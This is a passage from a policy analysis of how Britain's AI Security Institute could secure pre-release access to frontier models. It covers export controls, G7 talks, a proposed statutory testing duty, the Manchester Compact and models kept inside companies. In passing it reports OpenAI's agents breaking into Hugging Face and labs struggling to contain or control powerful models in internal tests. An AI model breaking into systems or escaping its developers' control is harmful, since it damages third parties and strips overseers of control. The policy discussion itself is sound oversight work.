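| Statutory testing duty in Britain | Parliament, then a regulator | Access to models sold in Britain | Developer and British taxpayers | Fines, a market ban or the courts | MPs and campaigners want binding powers; no government bill |
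| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | Possibly checks by independent experts | Not settled | Not settled | Burnham |

A fixed delay would at least let AISI plan its staffing. But it would protect an ally only if the developer also promised not to launch before the ally's turn, and a developer has little reason to promise that unless its competitors do too. The Straits Times reported that Washington again allows early sharing, so Britain would be foolish to volunteer for a delay unless it got something firmer in return.

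Sharing test results without the model is the easiest arrangement, and governments already do some of it. In a written answer to the UK Parliament in September, Lord Wood of Anfield, a British minister, said that AISI works closely with its foreign counterparts to share the latest information on what frontier models can do and the risks they pose. But one of the allies must have tested the model first, and AISI could not test Mythos 5.1.

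A standing export authorisation would remove the legal doubt that the June order created. It could name AISI and list the kinds of access it covers, including confidential briefings and work on a model's internals. It could also require the Commerce Department to give notice before suspending it. Two weeks' notice would let testers finish the test in the example. The authorisation wouldn't oblige any developer to share a model, so it would work best alongside a joint testing agreement, which would settle the timing.

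A developer could also promise to resist an order to cut off an ally. RUSI points to Microsoft, which has said it would go to court if any government told it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A similar promise to AISI would be worth having, but lawsuits are slow. The June controls ended after 18 days, before a court ruled on them.

### The G7 talks

Chatham House reports that there were attempts at the G7 summit in June to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable AI. It warns that limiting the scheme to certain countries would increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between those with access and those without. RUSI describes a more modest event, at which European leaders met President Trump, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other AI executives. The meeting did not cover the export order and produced nothing conclusive. Neither account names the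 government behind the scheme or gives its terms.

Seven governments would agree more easily than twenty, but G7 membership is a poor guide to who can test a model. A G7 scheme would leave out Singapore, Australia and South Korea, which all ran models in the international network's joint exercises, and include Canada, which has no public record of doing so. The scheme would make more sense for giving countries access to use models rather than test them, since banks and hospitals in all seven countries have systems to protect, whether or not their governments have good testers.

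### A legal duty in Britain

Britain's governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. The government later promised to consult on such rules and to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The statutory footing was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so it would not necessarily have let AISI demand a model from them.

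Parliament has since become less patient. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) told Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of its ten gaps, writing that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release".

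A British testing duty has many supporters. But at the hearing on 30 November, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further British legislation, and his government has set no timetable for an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

In the blog post *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie, a Labour supporter who has co-written a book chapter on British AI regulation, argues in detail for such a duty. The post proposes making testing before release mandatory, in effect by enforcing the promises that companies made at Seoul. It also gives a reason to expect less voluntary sharing in future. If AISI warns a company about a new danger and the company releases the model anyway, the warning could support a negligence claim, so the company's lawyers might prefer that AISI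 not examine the model at all.

One objection is that companies will tell AISI less if a regulator can punish them for what AISI finds. The post responds that Britain should keep the regulator separate from AISI and strictly limit what the two share, comparing this to arrangements in financial services. This is workable, but a regulator that can't see AISI's findings must do its own tests, and people who can test frontier models are scarce.

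A British law would also have limited reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but if a company refused, Britain would have to do without the model. The blog post argues that the power to refuse a model would strengthen Britain's negotiating position. It concedes that a ban wouldn't keep out a virus designed with an American model, but argues that having the model might not help much either, because making a killer virus is easier than stopping one.

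That reasoning is less persuasive for hacking. A model that finds security flaws also helps defenders repair them, so Britain would hurt its own hospitals and banks by banning it. The threat of a ban is probably least credible for the models that AISI most wants to test early. It would be more credible for a consumer chatbot with weak protection for children, whose British users could easily switch to another product.

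### The Manchester Compact

Burnham first proposed a global AI agreement in September, when he presented Britain as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four principles:

- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
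- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

AISI is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency and aims for agreement at a summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to developers that want an independent evaluation.

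None of the four principles guarantees a foreign institute access to an unreleased model. The one on independent experts comes closest, but it leaves open who chooses the experts and whether they see the model before release. Those details matter in the G20 because its members include China and Russia, and Washington would not accept a rule that let every member's institute test American models. The negotiators could instead let each country choose experts for its own developers and share the results with the rest. That would give most countries more than they have now, but Britain would need to make sure it kept the direct access it already has.

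Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. But it still needs Washington's tolerance to test American models before release, so it may find it hard to press the United States. The Trump administration also prefers deals with individual countries to decisions by large groups, according to Chatham House. Burnham seems aware of this, since he took care to credit President Trump with the word "guardrails".

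The timetable is slow compared with the technology. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the hacking tasks that models can complete would get almost six times longer between Burnham's announcement and the summit a year later. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit. A smaller agreement between Britain and the United States on the timing of tests could come much sooner, because their institutes already know how to work together.

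### Models that stay inside the company

A promise of access before release has no effect if the developer never releases the model, and this became a practical problem in November 2026. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. It also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Six days later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

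A pause like this is easy to defend as a way to protect the public, but it also means that a developer could use a model internally every day for a year without having to let AISI test it. Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Thieves could steal the model's weights, its agents could attack other companies, as OpenAI's did in July, and its work could shape the next model.

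British politicians have begun to address this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on internal use, training and containment among the ten gaps it identified. Burnham told MPs that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", could check how developers manage risks. Experts working there could see a model whether or not the company planned to sell it. Burnham has not said whether they would be foreign officials, or what they could report to their own governments.

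A company can supervise a few named experts embedded in one building more easily than remote users in several countries, and the experts can see how staff use a model as well as how it performs in a test. But they would also learn how the company trains its models, and that knowledge could be very valuable to a competitor. A British official who studied a model's internals in San Francisco might need an American export licence even if they took nothing home. The company would probably want a veto over what the experts published, and an ally should settle the limits of that veto before sending anyone.

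A simpler option is to tie the test's deadline to something other than release. A developer could promise AISI a test within a month of finishing a model's training, or before the developer's staff begin to rely on the model. Amodei has already created a possible opening for this, because Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. If Anthropic agreed, the British test in the example would fit exactly into that wait and would delay no launch.

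Anthropic can end its experiment at any time. A company that keeps training a model after the test may also soon be using a version AISI has never seen. Repeating the test every few months would help with this second problem, but it would take staff time on both sides.

AISI would also have to know that the model exists. The EU's AI Act requires developers to tell the Commission about their most advanced models during development, but no British law requires them to tell AISI. Unless the developer chose to tell it, AISI might have to learn about the model from the press.
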